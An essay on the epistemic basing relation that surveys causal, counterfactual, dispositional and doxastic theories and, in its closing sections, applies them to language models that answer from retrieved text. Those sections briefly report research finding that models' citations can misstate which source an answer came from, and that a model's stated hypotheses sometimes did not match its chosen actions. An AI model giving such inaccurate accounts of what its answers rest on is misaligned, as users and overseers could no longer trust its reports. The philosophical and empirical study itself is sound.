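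*What the tortoise should do* (2024) describes a general dilemma for accounts of basing. According to the paper, accounts that appeal to a neutral process leave out the person's own grasp of what her reasons mean, while accounts that appeal to principles linking reason and belief demand too much thought and threaten a regress. The objection to neutral processes seems to apply to McCain's direct causes, and to Turri's habits if Joe's habit counts as one of them. Ye brings the person's own view of her reasons back in, but requires a belief about support that a small child may not have.

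## Is it enough that the reason would have produced the belief?

McCain, Turri and Ye all hold that a belief is based on a reason only if the reason causes the belief. In 1971 the philosopher Keith Lehrer described a lawyer who seems to base a belief on an argument that has no effect on him. Philosophers who accept Lehrer's description need some other connection between reason and belief, and one candidate is that the reason would have caused the belief in different circumstances.

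### The superstitious lawyer

The evidence indicates that the lawyer's client committed seven gruesome murders, and everyone believes he also committed an eighth. The lawyer, who has absolute faith in tarot cards, consults them and comes to believe that the client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated argument that he recognises as showing the client's innocence. But the murders are so horrible that he, like everyone else, badly wants to believe that one man killed all eight victims. Only his faith in the cards, not the argument, is strong enough to overcome this desire.

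Lehrer holds that the argument gives the lawyer knowledge that his client is innocent. Knowledge needs a good basis, and the cards are not one. The lawyer's belief must therefore be based on the argument, even though the argument doesn't cause it.

Alvin Goldman found the example "unconvincing". He thought that if the lawyer believes in his client's innocence solely because of the cards, the lawyer doesn't know it and isn't even justified in believing it. As *Epistemic Reasons II* points out, Lehrer needs the argument to make no difference to the belief, because a reason that helps to sustain a belief is still one of its causes. This makes it much less obvious that the lawyer knows his client is innocent.

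Korcz reports Robert Audi's reasons for the denial. If the cards had indicated that the client was guilty, the lawyer would have believed it. He would have trusted the cards even if the client had been guilty and they had wrongly indicated innocence. If they had indicated that the client's spouse was guilty, he would have believed that too. So it is only luck that his belief is true.

Korcz replies that these points depend on the cards being unreliable. Lehrer could instead suppose that the cards are completely reliable and that the lawyer knows this. This removes the luck but weakens Lehrer's case. Reliable cards would themselves be a good reason, so the lawyer could know from them that his client is innocent, and his knowledge would no longer show that he based his belief on the argument.

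Bondy and Carter, in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, defend part of Lehrer's verdict. They allow that the lawyer may not know his client is innocent, since he could easily have drawn a different card. But they think he infers his client's innocence from the evidence, and that this is enough for his belief to be based on it. In their simpler case, a lawyer works for a group of brain scientists who have stopped the evidence about her client from affecting what she believes about his guilt. She reasons carefully, recognises that the evidence is good, and believes he is innocent. They find it intuitive that she has drawn an inference from the evidence.

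This removes the distracting cards and murders, but it doesn't specify what causes her belief, and that seems to matter. If she believes her client is innocent because he has a kind face, she is rather like Miss Not, the juror who convicts on looks, except that she understands the evidence better.

There is also some doubt about whether anyone could be like Lehrer's lawyer. If he accepts the premises of a proof and sees that they establish his client's innocence, but would still think the client guilty without the cards, he hardly seems to have grasped the proof. Perhaps the argument has convinced him, but he is in denial and needs the cards only to admit it. People who imagine him this way may be right to say that he knows, but in that case the argument is a cause of his belief.

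### Spare causes

An effect is overdetermined when more than one cause is at work and each would have been enough without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle. All five legs hold the table up, though the corner legs would be enough on their own, and so would the middle one.

Preemption is different. In an example Korcz uses, a timer switches on a lamp that someone in the room would have switched on if the timer had failed. The timer causes the lamp to light, and the person does nothing.

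Beliefs can have either structure. If someone has two good reasons, each enough to convince her, and both sustain her belief in the normal way, causal theorists can accept that she bases it on both. The harder case is a belief structured like the lamp, where one reason sustains the belief and another would sustain it if the first were missing.

The lamp example also shows a problem with testing for causes by asking whether the effect would have happened without them. The lamp would still have come on without the timer, so the test wrongly implies that the timer didn't light it. A theory of basing that relies on such a test will have trouble whenever a person has a backup reason.

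### Swain's theory

Marshall Swain, in work from 1979 onwards, tried to keep basing a broadly causal matter while agreeing with Lehrer about the lawyer. He called certain standby reasons pseudo-overdeterminants. They don't actually overdetermine the belief, because they do no work, but they would have worked in suitable circumstances. By his 1981 definition, an event c is a pseudo-overdeterminant of an event e if:

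1. c is not a cause of e;
2. one or more other events, D, are causes of e;
3. if none of the events in D had occurred, but c and e had occurred anyway, a causal chain would have led from c to e.

For beliefs, c is the person's having the reason, e is her belief, and D contains the belief's actual causes. Swain counts a belief as based on a reason if the reason causes or pseudo-overdetermines it. He also counts reasons further back in a chain, as long as each link is one of these two kinds. So on Swain's account, unlike McCain's, Sally's belief about quiet trains can be based on the rain.

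With the words "had occurred anyway", Swain asks us to imagine the situation most like the actual one in which the person still has both the reason and the belief, but the actual causes are gone. Her other beliefs and reasons should change as little as possible. If we only removed the actual causes, she might, in Korcz's example, have been run over by a bus before she formed any belief.

The lawyer's belief meets the definition if we follow the instructions exactly. We remove his belief about what the cards indicated, but keep his belief that his client is innocent and his acceptance of the argument. Without the cards, his desire to believe in a single murderer would have prevented him from believing in the client's innocence, so to keep that belief we must remove the desire too. Only the desire stopped the argument from convincing him, so without it, the argument causes the belief. The argument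 is therefore a pseudo-overdeterminant, and the lawyer bases his belief on it.

This is ingenious, but it depends heavily on the supposition. If we removed only the cards, the lawyer would go back to doubting his client's innocence, as Lehrer stipulated. The argument produces the belief only if we also remove the desire that makes the argument powerless. It is also unclear whether Swain's method covers the lawyer with the brain scientists. Their interference, unlike the desire, is compatible with her believing in her client's innocence, so keeping the belief doesn't obviously require us to remove the interference.

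Swain's theory may also count too many beliefs as based on evidence. Miss Not has paid close attention to the evidence against Mansour. Suppose we remove her impression that he looks suspicious, but keep her belief in his guilt and her awareness of the evidence. Unless she is unresponsive to evidence, the evidence is now most likely what convinces her. The theory would then imply that she already bases her belief on the evidence, as Miss Knowit does, and merely has a bad basis as well, so it would miss the difference that the two jurors illustrate.

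Jonathan Kvanvig objected that a belief can have several standby causes. The lawyer might also have visited a fortune teller who told him that his client was innocent. Without the cards, he would have believed the fortune teller, and the argument still wouldn't have produced his belief. Korcz thinks Swain can deal with this by removing the fortune teller too, along with any other standby cause that would have produced the belief before the argument could. In another of Kvanvig's variants, if the lawyer hadn't been reading the cards, he would instead have read a newspaper story that cleared his client. Korcz replies that this is irrelevant, because Swain keeps the lawyer's actual situation fixed as far as possible, and the lawyer never read the story.

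### The pendulum

Joseph Tolliver raised a more serious problem in 1982. A physics student has learned that a pendulum's length determines its period, the time it takes to complete a swing, and that the period determines the length. For small swings, the relation is

T = 2π√(L/g)

where T is the period, L the length and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. She measures a pendulum and finds that it is 1 metre long, and she calculates that its period is about 2 seconds. Her belief about the period is based on her belief about the length. Her belief about the length is based on her measurement, and certainly not on the period, which she has only just worked out from it.

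To apply Swain's definition to her belief about the length, we remove its actual cause, the measurement, but keep her beliefs about the length and the period. According to Tolliver, her belief about the period would then cause her belief about the length, because she knows that a pendulum with a period of 2 seconds is 1 metre long. Her belief about the period therefore pseudo-overdetermines her belief about the length, so on Swain's theory the length belief is based on the period belief. Each belief is then a basis for the other, although she reasoned in only one direction.

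The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a natural reply, which is to restrict the changes we may make to the student's situation. To get from the period to the length, she would have to draw an inference that she hasn't drawn. If we rule out new inferences, the period no longer counts as a basis for her belief about the length. This restriction doesn't affect the lawyer, since he has already worked through his argument.

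The restriction looks reasonable, but it doesn't rule out Korcz's case of a doubtful lawyer. A card reading persuades the lawyer that her client is innocent, and that his character is the only reason he is. She therefore rejects the argument that he couldn't have obtained the eighth murder weapon, and supposes that he somehow did. She plainly doesn't base her belief on an argument she rejects. But without the card reading she wouldn't have doubted the argument, and it would have convinced her, so Swain's theory counts it as a basis for her belief.

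Swain could insist that we keep the doubt while removing the cards. But then the doubt would have a new cause or no cause, and Korcz argues that either would be a bigger departure from the actual situation than letting the doubt lapse. He suspects that a modified version of the case would defeat any further restriction. Swain's theory gives the right answers if we hold the right things fixed, but it is hard to say what those are without already knowing what the belief is based on. McCain's list of factors raises a similar difficulty.

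### Bondy's defence of counterfactuals

Korcz grants that every reason for which a person believes something is at least a counterfactual cause, meaning one that would have produced the belief under some conditions. But he doesn't see how to turn this into a satisfactory definition. In 2016, by contrast, Patrick Bondy argued that a plausible account of basing must use counterfactual concepts, and he set out two related accounts that do.

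Bondy and Carter, in *The Basing Relation and the Impossibility of the Debasing Demon*, present his and Swain's idea as an addition to a causal account. On this view, a reason that doesn't cause a belief can still be its basis if it would cause the belief in nearby situations where the actual cause is absent and the person still has both the reason and the belief. They acknowledge that this condition is "widely rejected".

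Bondy and Carter apply the counterfactual condition to an argument for scepticism by Jonathan Schaffer. Schaffer imagines a demon that makes a woman believe she has hands on the basis of a blind guess, and later makes it seem to her that she believed it because she could see them. Her belief is true, but it apparently isn't knowledge, because it has the wrong basis. Suppose she now has the visual evidence too. If we took away the guess but left the belief and the evidence in place, the evidence would cause the belief. On the counterfactual condition, she therefore already bases her belief on what she sees, and the demon has failed. Bondy and Carter think the demon also fails on the other leading accounts, so their case doesn't depend on this condition. A critic could reasonably think that the condition defeats the demon too easily, because it treats good evidence she has but isn't using as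 if she were using it.

Bondy's broader claim, that a theory of basing needs counterfactuals of some kind, is easier to accept. McCain's imaginary experimenter also asks what would happen to a belief if its causes were different, and dispositions, which are central to Turri's account, concern how something would behave in certain circumstances. One can accept the broader claim and still deny that a reason becomes a basis because it *would* have caused the belief.

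### Losing the reason

We can also remove the reason itself and see whether the belief survives, instead of removing the other causes to see whether the reason would take over. Ian Evans defended an account like this in 2013. Roughly, according to Bondy (2017) in *Epistemic basing relation*, a person bases a belief on a reason if and only if she is disposed to revise or give up the belief when she loses the reason. Bondy and Carter list Evans's account as an alternative to causal accounts and to accounts that appeal to what the believer thinks of her reasons.

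The idea fits Miss Knowit, who will reconsider if the case against Mansour collapses. It also implies, as Goldman thought, that Lehrer's lawyer doesn't base his belief on his argument. If he discovered a flaw in it, he would go on believing in his client's innocence because of the cards. The idea also gives the right result for Al, who saw Sylvia and spilled his tea. If Al learned that the woman was someone else, he would still believe that his leg hurts.

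Evans's account has more difficulty with strange causes that keep operating. *Epistemic Reasons II* adapts Turri's example of Wilt so that a malfunction in his brain makes his belief about the lettuce sustain his prediction about the Patriots. If Wilt would drop the prediction if he learned that the lettuce was fine, the rough formula implies that the lettuce is his reason for it. Evans could require a more settled disposition than a malfunction provides. But a person can have a settled habit of this kind while believing that the two things are unconnected, and it would be odd to call the first her reason for believing the second. Vahid, in *Dispositions and the problem of the basing relation*, likewise argues that existing appeals to dispositions fail to exclude deviant causal chains.

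A person with two sufficient reasons poses a different problem. Neta's *Basing Is Conjuring* describes So-Hyun, who sees a hairless dog and recalls that dogs that look like that are typically Chinese Cresteds. At the same moment, her friend Adede points at it and calls it a Chinese Crested. So-Hyun now has two independent reasons to believe this. We can add that both reasons contribute to her belief and that either alone would convince her.

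If Adede admits to guessing, So-Hyun will keep her belief because the dog still looks like a Chinese Crested. If she instead finds out that she has misremembered what the breed looks like, she will keep it because of what Adede said. Losing either reason alone wouldn't make her give up the belief. The dispositional formula, taken as a prediction of what she would do, therefore implies that she bases it on neither reason, though the natural answer is that she bases it on both.

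One repair is to consider the reasons together. So-Hyun would give up her belief if she lost both, so we could count each reason as a basis because it belongs to a group on which the belief depends. To keep irrelevant facts out, we could require that the belief not depend on any smaller part of the group. This gives the right answer in So-Hyun's original case, but not if she simply takes Adede's word for it and her memory of the breed would have influenced her only if Adede had kept quiet. She would still keep her belief after losing either reason and give it up after losing both, so the repaired test would count both as bases, even though her memory plays no part in her belief.

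Another repair uses the fact that something can have a disposition without showing it. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it won't break if someone drops it. Similarly, in the original case, So-Hyun may be disposed to give up her belief on losing Adede's testimony, even though her memory of the breed would keep her from doing so. We could then say that she has two such hidden dispositions when she believes for both reasons, and only one when she simply trusts Adede. This seems right. But the obvious explanation for the difference is that two reasons sustain her belief in the first case and only one does in the second. That explanation is causal, and the dispositional account was meant to be an alternative to causal ones.

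### Does a reason on standby count?

Turri's butcher, Butch, is a useful test because he has an excellent second reason for his belief but doesn't use it. Suppose he relies only on the scale, although he could have judged the slab's weight by eye. Unknown to him, the scale is stuck at 25 pounds, and the slab happens to weigh exactly that.

If a standby reason counts as a basis, Butch's belief is based partly on his expert eye, and he may well know what the slab weighs. Otherwise, his only basis is a broken scale, and he is right by luck. The second answer seems better, because he didn't use his skill. A defender of Swain could point out that if Butch noticed that the scale was stuck, he would look at the meat and believe the same thing. This makes his belief more secure than that of a novice reading the same scale. His skill explains why he would keep the belief if he noticed the fault, but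 it doesn't explain why he has it now.

Much of the disagreement is about which of these two things a basis should explain. Goldman and Turri require the reason that is actually responsible for the belief, while Swain and Bondy also accept reasons that would take over if that one were absent. Lehrer's lawyer is the strongest example for the broader view, but unlike Butch, he has thought his argument through and accepted it. Korcz's doubtful lawyer has the same kind of argument ready to take over but rejects it, and hardly anyone would say that she bases her belief on it. This contrast suggests that if Lehrer's verdict is attractive, it is because the lawyer recognises that his argument is good, not because the argument would have produced his belief without the cards.

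## Does the believer have to regard the reason as a good one?

Lehrer's lawyer thinks his argument proves that his client is innocent, while Korcz's doubtful lawyer rejects hers. This difference is the important one according to doxastic accounts of basing ("doxastic" means concerning belief), which involve a meta-belief that a given reason is a good one for a given belief. On the strong version, this meta-belief is enough to base the belief on the reason. On a weaker version, the meta-belief is necessary, but the reason must also cause the belief.

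### Tolliver: the meta-belief is enough

Joseph Tolliver proposed a strong version in 1982. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted to agree with Lehrer about the lawyer while avoiding the trouble that his own pendulum case makes for Swain. In Tolliver's account, a person bases a belief on a reason at a given time if and only if:

1. she holds the belief and accepts the reason;
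2. she believes that the truth of the reason is evidence for the truth of the belief;
3. if she were accepting the reason for the first time at that moment, she would become more confident that the belief is at least as likely to be true as she now takes it to be.

None of these conditions requires the reason to cause the belief. The third is there to establish which belief is based on the other in the pendulum case. When the student first learns the length, she becomes more confident about the period. But working out the period doesn't make her more confident about the length, because she needed the length to calculate it. So she bases her belief about the period on the length, not the other way round.

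This result depends on how we imagine her learning the period. If she had timed the pendulum with a stopwatch, the period would have been new evidence about the length. Tolliver has to assume that she would learn it by calculation, as she actually did, so his account still relies on some facts about where her beliefs came from.

Miss Not, the juror who convicts on looks, is a bigger problem for Tolliver. Suppose she recognises that the evidence against Mansour is good, but only his suspicious looks convince her. She meets the first two conditions and probably the third, since hearing such evidence for the first time would presumably make her more confident. Tolliver would have to say that she bases her belief on the evidence, just as Miss Knowit does. Bondy and Carter report Turri's related objection that the strong version makes it impossible by definition to think a reason is good and still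 decide not to base a belief on it. Yet a juror might think a confession is good evidence, set it aside after the judge rules it inadmissible, and make up her mind from the fingerprints.

The Stanford Encyclopedia also cites Adam Leite for the strong version, but his position is more qualified. In *Believing One's Reasons Are Good* (2008), he argues mainly that basing a belief on a reason *requires* regarding the reason as a good one. He adds that someone who sincerely defends a belief with an argument thereby makes the argument's premises her reasons, unless she is being irrational.

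### Audi: the meta-belief is necessary

The weaker version gives the right answer about Miss Not, because the evidence doesn't cause her belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes this version to Helen Longino and Robert Audi. However, Korcz, who wrote that entry, had earlier grouped Longino with Tolliver.

Audi argued in a 1986 paper that a meta-belief is needed as well as a causal link, because a reason should guide a belief and not merely cause it. A driver who hears his brakes squeak may conclude that they are worn, but he won't conclude that he is being a nuisance unless he also thinks that squeaky brakes make a driver a nuisance. Audi thinks this is because reasons tend to produce only the beliefs that a person takes them to support. He therefore requires a "connecting belief" that the reason supports the conclusion. This belief and the reason must together explain why the person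 holds the conclusion, and the person must be disposed to cite them without first searching for reasons. Audi applies the requirement only to beliefs based on other beliefs, not to those based on perception.

Korcz replies that causes can be selective without any connecting belief. Seeing a blue mug doesn't make people believe just anything, and Audi himself doesn't require a meta-belief there. Korcz also imagines a viewer who gets so caught up in a Pepsi commercial that he comes to believe Pepsi is good because its advertisements are clever. If he put the connection into words, he would find it ridiculous and reject the reason. Until then, he would happily cite the advertisements if asked why he thinks Pepsi is good. This is a good counterexample to a requirement of explicit belief, since people often have reasons they would be embarrassed to spell out. Audi could answer that the viewer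 treats clever advertisements as a sign of a good drink without ever thinking so in words.

Leite supports the requirement with an imaginary conversation. A man says his lawn has moles, and gives as his reasons that it is full of holes, hillocks and collapsed tunnels. When someone asks whether these are good reasons to think so, he says he has no idea. The reply is bizarre, and Leite suggests that considerations can't be a person's reasons if she doesn't even regard them as reasons.

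Suppose Miss Knowit infers Mansour's guilt from the fingerprints and believes that the fingerprints support this conclusion. Leite denies that the second belief is another premise. If it were, the requirement would apparently lead to a regress, because she would need a third belief, that the two premises together support the conclusion, and so on without end. In a story by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise traps Achilles in such a regress by getting him to write down his rule of inference as one more premise. According to Leite, inferring guilt from the fingerprints because one sees that they indicate guilt is different from inferring it from the fingerprints *and* the statement that they indicate guilt.

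He ultimately explains seeing something as a reason in terms of abilities, such as recognising what a consideration supports or counts against, using it to defend a belief, and responding to challenges. This stops the regress, but it makes the requirement look less like a belief and more like the habits of thought in Turri's causal account.

### Children, unknown reasons and a cult

A small child who hears keys in the door and concludes that her father is home seems to have a reason, even if she has no concept of evidence. Defenders of doxastic accounts can reply that non-conceptual awareness is enough. As in Moser's account, the child can be aware that the sound indicates her father's arrival without putting this into words. Leite replies instead that adults may be able to have kinds of justification that toddlers and dogs can't. That seems right about responsibility for one's beliefs. But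 the child still holds her belief for a reason, so the first reply is better here.

It is harder to explain how people can have reasons they are unaware of. Bondy and Carter use an example from Peter Markie, the belief that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066. Many people are justified in believing this but have no idea what their reasons are. They can't regard those reasons as good, and non-conceptual awareness doesn't help, because they aren't aware of the reasons at all. A defender could suggest that their reason is now that they feel sure, as in the example about tigers.

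That suggestion won't work for Korcz's case of Wiley, who has read so much about roadrunners and watched so many films of them that his head is full of their images. Driving through the desert, he sees a small blur cross the road. He believes he has seen a roadrunner because he knows that a small blur in this desert is probably one. But he mistakenly thinks he saw the bird clearly, so if asked, he would cite the clear view and never his background knowledge. Korcz thinks his belief is nevertheless based on that knowledge and the blur. Audi would say that Wiley believes *because of* what he knows about roadrunners, but not *for* that reason. This is consistent, but it means that Wiley's only reason is a clear view he never had, which is odd to say of someone who identifies roadrunners reliably.

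The final objection applies only to the strong version. Ezekiel belongs to a cult and believes everything its leader, Exidor, tells him. Exidor tells him that his faith in God supports all his other beliefs, and Ezekiel accepts this. The strong version implies that he now bases all his other beliefs on his belief in God, including his belief that it is raining. But he still believes it is raining because he can see the rain. Tolliver's third condition might exclude some of these beliefs, but Ezekiel is so obedient that coming to believe in God might well make him more confident of all of them.

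### Korcz: two routes to a basis

In 2000 Korcz proposed a causal-doxastic theory, on which a reason can become the basis of a belief in two ways. The person must still have the reason, so forgotten reasons don't count. In the slightly simplified form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, the causal route has two conditions:

1. the reason helps to cause or sustain the belief, through a chain that consists only of her beliefs, perceptions, sensations and inferences;
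2. she has not rejected the reason.

Someone can reject a claim as a reason but still believe it. Suppose a woman considers Pablo Neruda a great poet because she believes that he was a revolutionary and that all great poets are revolutionaries. She later notices that the inference is invalid. By then she also believes that Neruda won the Nobel Prize in Literature and that all its winners are great poets. She still believes her old premises, but they are no longer her reasons for considering him great.

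The doxastic route doesn't require the reason to cause the belief. Instead:

1. she believes, or is directly aware, that the reason is a good one for the belief;
2. the reason and the belief both help to cause this meta-belief, in the way that the causal route requires;
3. she has no contrary meta-belief.

The second condition excludes Ezekiel. He thinks his belief in God supports his belief about the rain only because Exidor said so, and neither belief produced that thought. He can't use the causal route either, because his belief in God doesn't cause his belief about the rain. But Lehrer's lawyer can use the doxastic route if his argument and his belief in his client's innocence both help to explain why he thinks the argument is good.

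The causal route also rules out Al's belief about Sylvia, since dropping a cup of tea is not a belief, perception, sensation or inference. Korcz admits that this doesn't fully solve the problem of deviant chains, because it is hard to say which events belong inside a person's thinking. Wilt's brain malfunction, for instance, leads directly from one belief to another.

Critics may object that the theory is ad hoc. Basing is presumably a single relation, and joining two quite different conditions with "or" doesn't seem to explain what it is. The objection is especially tempting if the doxastic route exists only to accommodate the lawyer. Korcz replies that both routes are ways of taking proper account of what a reason shows. A reason can simply persuade someone, or she can reflect on it and judge it good. A purely causal theory makes this reflection superfluous, which he finds implausible because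 evaluating one's own beliefs is such a distinctive part of human thought.

The reply shows what the two routes have in common, but it doesn't establish that judging a reason to be good is a way of holding a belief for that reason. Suppose Miss Not's suspicion prompts her to go through the evidence, and she correctly judges that it shows Mansour's guilt. Her belief and the evidence both help produce this judgement, so on Korcz's theory she now bases her belief on the evidence. Yet if the evidence were discredited the next day, she would withdraw the judgement but still believe, because of his looks, that he is guilty.

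### The debasing demon

In a 2010 paper, Jonathan Schaffer introduced the demon that makes a woman guess she has hands and later think she believed it because she saw them. He calls it the debasing demon because it leaves beliefs true and evidence good but makes the beliefs rest on something else. Bondy and Carter quote the three premises behind it: knowledge requires a belief that is properly based on the evidence, any belief can arise on an improper basis, and when a belief does arise that way, it can always seem later as if the person had based it properly.

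Descartes's demon deceives people about the world, but it can't make anyone falsely believe that she exists, because she has to exist to be deceived. Schaffer's demon could leave her beliefs true but make her hold them as guesses. It could do this even to her belief that she exists, so it seems to threaten all knowledge.

Bondy and Carter reply that the demon is impossible on every leading account of basing. On the strong doxastic version, the woman bases her belief that she has hands on what she sees, because she thinks it is a good reason for that belief. On the weaker version, the guess can't be her basis because she doesn't regard it as a good reason. On a causal account with Turri's requirement, the guess isn't her basis either, because the demon's interference doesn't manifest any of her own habits of thought.

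But only the first of these answers gives her a good basis. The other two imply that she doesn't base her belief on the guess, but not that she bases it on what she sees. She may then have no basis at all, in which case, by Schaffer's first premise, she still doesn't know that she has hands. The demon as Schaffer describes it would be impossible, but a very similar one would threaten knowledge just as much. In *Debasing Skepticism Refuted* (2015), Conee instead grants that the demon is possible but denies that it strengthens any case for scepticism.

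Bondy and Carter also question the assumption that a belief's basis is independent of what the person says in its defence. Leite (2004), in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, calls this assumption the Spectatorial Conception, because it treats people as observers of their own reasons. He compares stating a reason to stating an intention. Someone who sincerely says "I intend to go" normally settles what she intends, rather than offering a hypothesis about herself. Similarly, if we ask someone for her reasons and she answers "To the best of my knowledge, they are these", we may well tell her to make up her mind. Leite allows exceptions, such as when a person is irrational. But if sincere statements normally settle what people's reasons are, the woman can defeat the demon by sincerely saying that she believes she has hands because she sees them.

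### Do people report their reasons accurately?

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described experiments in which people often explained their own responses incorrectly. In one, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had any effect.

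In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to prompt particular answers later. Learning "ocean–moon", for example, was meant to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as an explanation. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect.

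Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that a word pair may have been only one of several causes, so the students may have been right that something else mattered more. They also accept that some people may have denied the effect of the stockings' position to avoid looking silly.

Neither experiment clearly shows that people misreport their *reasons*. The position of a pair of stockings isn't evidence of their quality, so it resembles a brain lesion more than a reason. A shopper might choose a pair because it looks finer to her, without knowing that its position made it look that way. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related criticism that sceptical interpretations of the stocking experiment confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, which is what introspection should reveal.

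A third experiment is harder to explain in this way. Students watched an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold, but whose appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions. Most who saw the warm version found these features attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group said the features had made them like him less, but the comparison between the groups suggests that disliking him had made the features irritating. These students named something that could be a reason for disliking a person, but it apparently wasn't why they disliked him.

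Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues found a more striking error in 2005, which they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. Three times, he used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead. Participants detected no more than 26% of these switches, even counting those they reported only afterwards. When they missed a switch, they usually explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by mentioning a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

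Leite could say that a participant who praises the earrings does now prefer this face for that reason. But the earrings can't be why she chose the other face a moment earlier. Even if her sincere statement determines what her reason is from now on, it is only evidence about what her reason was, and in these experiments such statements were often poor evidence.

The researchers later found the same effect with jam and tea in a supermarket, where shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. But people may notice more switches with help. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, and guided some participants in carefully recalling how they had made each choice before asking them to explain it. Most of these participants noticed the switch, compared with about a third of those without this help.

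## What should groundedness mean for a model that answers from retrieved text?

Theories of basing are about people's beliefs and their reasons for holding them. To apply these theories to a language model, we can put its answer in place of the belief and a retrieved passage in place of the reason. We then ask whether the model gave the answer because of the passage's content.

On a causal account, the answer relies on the passage if the passage caused it in the right way. On Swain's counterfactual account, it is enough that the passage would have caused the answer if the actual cause had been absent. A doxastic account requires the model to treat the passage as a good reason for the answer, in some sense of "treat".

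### Answers without beliefs

The causal and counterfactual versions don't require models to have beliefs. If someone photocopies one of two identical letters, the copy comes from that letter, even though the photocopier has no beliefs and the copy would have looked the same either way. Similarly, whether Racim's date came from the encyclopaedia entry or from the model's memory depends on how the model produced it. The doxastic version needs a stand-in for the meta-belief. A citation can serve as one because it presents the passage as support for the answer, whether or not the model has any opinion about it.

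Even if models have beliefs, their answers needn't express them. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a number, such as a year, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. In about a quarter of cases, the answer from the largest model they tested gave the false value, followed by the value the model remembered and a warning that the source seemed to be wrong. If that model has a belief about the number, it is presumably the remembered value, but the false value in its answer still came from the passages.

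Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, argues that basing is a relation between mental states, and quotes Ian Evans's remark that a belief can't be based on a brain tumour or a cup of tea. A passage and an answer are texts, so on this view an answer isn't literally based on a passage. We can accept this and say instead that the answer relies on the passage. But relying on a passage doesn't automatically justify an answer, whereas basing her belief on good evidence is supposed to justify Miss Knowit's belief.

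Moore also endorses a reply to the problem of deviant causes that applies well to models. A reason must cause a belief in virtue of its logical relation to the belief. Seeing Sylvia led the man to believe that his leg hurt because the sight rattled him, not because it was evidence of pain. Similarly, the entry must produce the model's answer by stating Racim's date of birth. If the entry produces the answer only by mentioning his brother Omar, the model hasn't relied on it for the date.

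### Do models have beliefs and reasons?

*Are language models rational?* (2024) presents a simple argument that language models have beliefs. Models can say what the capital of France is, so it is natural to say that they know it, and knowledge is a kind of belief. A sceptic will reply that "know" is used loosely here. The paper treats whether a model's internal states are beliefs as a further question, since a state can represent something without being a belief. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further with their "Whole Hog Thesis", which holds that ChatGPT can know, believe, desire and wonder about things, much as humans do. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) criticises them for moving too quickly from what ChatGPT says to what it means, given what we know about how it works.

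Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well such attributions predict what language models do. They asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases, for instance whether a patient had kidney disease, whether to test for it, and whether to accept a bet on it. From some of the responses they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions typically explained 60–90% of the variation. Weaker models were much less predictable. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief consists in this predictability. We also learn little about basing from their result, because a number that predicts what a model will do doesn't show which evidence the number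 came from.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, instead propose that a representation inside the model counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The use standard, roughly that the representation affects what the model does, is the closest to basing.

Others deny that models have reasons at all. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, distinguishes following a rule from merely conforming to it. Someone who asserts something commits to it, and must defend or withdraw it if challenged. Sambrotta thinks models only reproduce the patterns of this practice, so their outputs only simulate assertions. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) attributes the difference to social standing, which people confer on one another, and not to a capacity that a model might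 have or lack. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that models do not judge when they generate text, however closely the results resemble human judgements. By contrast, *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that current models arguably already respond to reasons to some extent.

These disagreements matter for whether a model can be justified or responsible, but much less for whether it relied on a particular text. A system that only reproduces patterns can still have taken a date from one text and not another, and its citation can be wrong about which one.

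### An argument that basing is absent

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, applies the basing relation directly to models and concludes that their outputs "systematically lack proper basing relations". The evidence comes from two tasks, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the main model. In one, the model tried to make small programs run faster by adding hints for the compiler, the software that turns code into machine instructions. In the other, it adjusted the training settings of an image classifier. In each round, it received measurements, produced a hypothesis about the problem and chose a change.

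On the compiler task, 72% of the changes helped, but only 41% of the hypotheses fitted the measurements that followed. On the training task, 60% of the changes helped and 90% of the hypotheses fitted. In one compiler run, the model aimed to reduce the number of times the processor failed to find data in its fast memory. The program sped up slightly, but that number hardly changed. In a training run, the model correctly identified why training had become unstable, but its remedy made the results worse. Chacón Sartori infers that the model doesn't base its actions on its explanations.

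The figures do show that good explanations and good actions don't always occur together. But people often act on mistaken reasons, or act on good reasons and fail. If a doctor prescribes a drug because of a false theory about how it works, the theory is still the reason for the prescription, even if the patient recovers. To find out whether the model chose its changes because of its hypotheses, one would have to alter the hypotheses and see whether it chose differently.

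The experiments also concern the link between an explanation and an action, not the link between a passage and an answer. If anything, they suggest that the model did rely on the information it was given. Chacón Sartori attributes the accurate hypotheses in the training task to informative measurements dominating the model's output.

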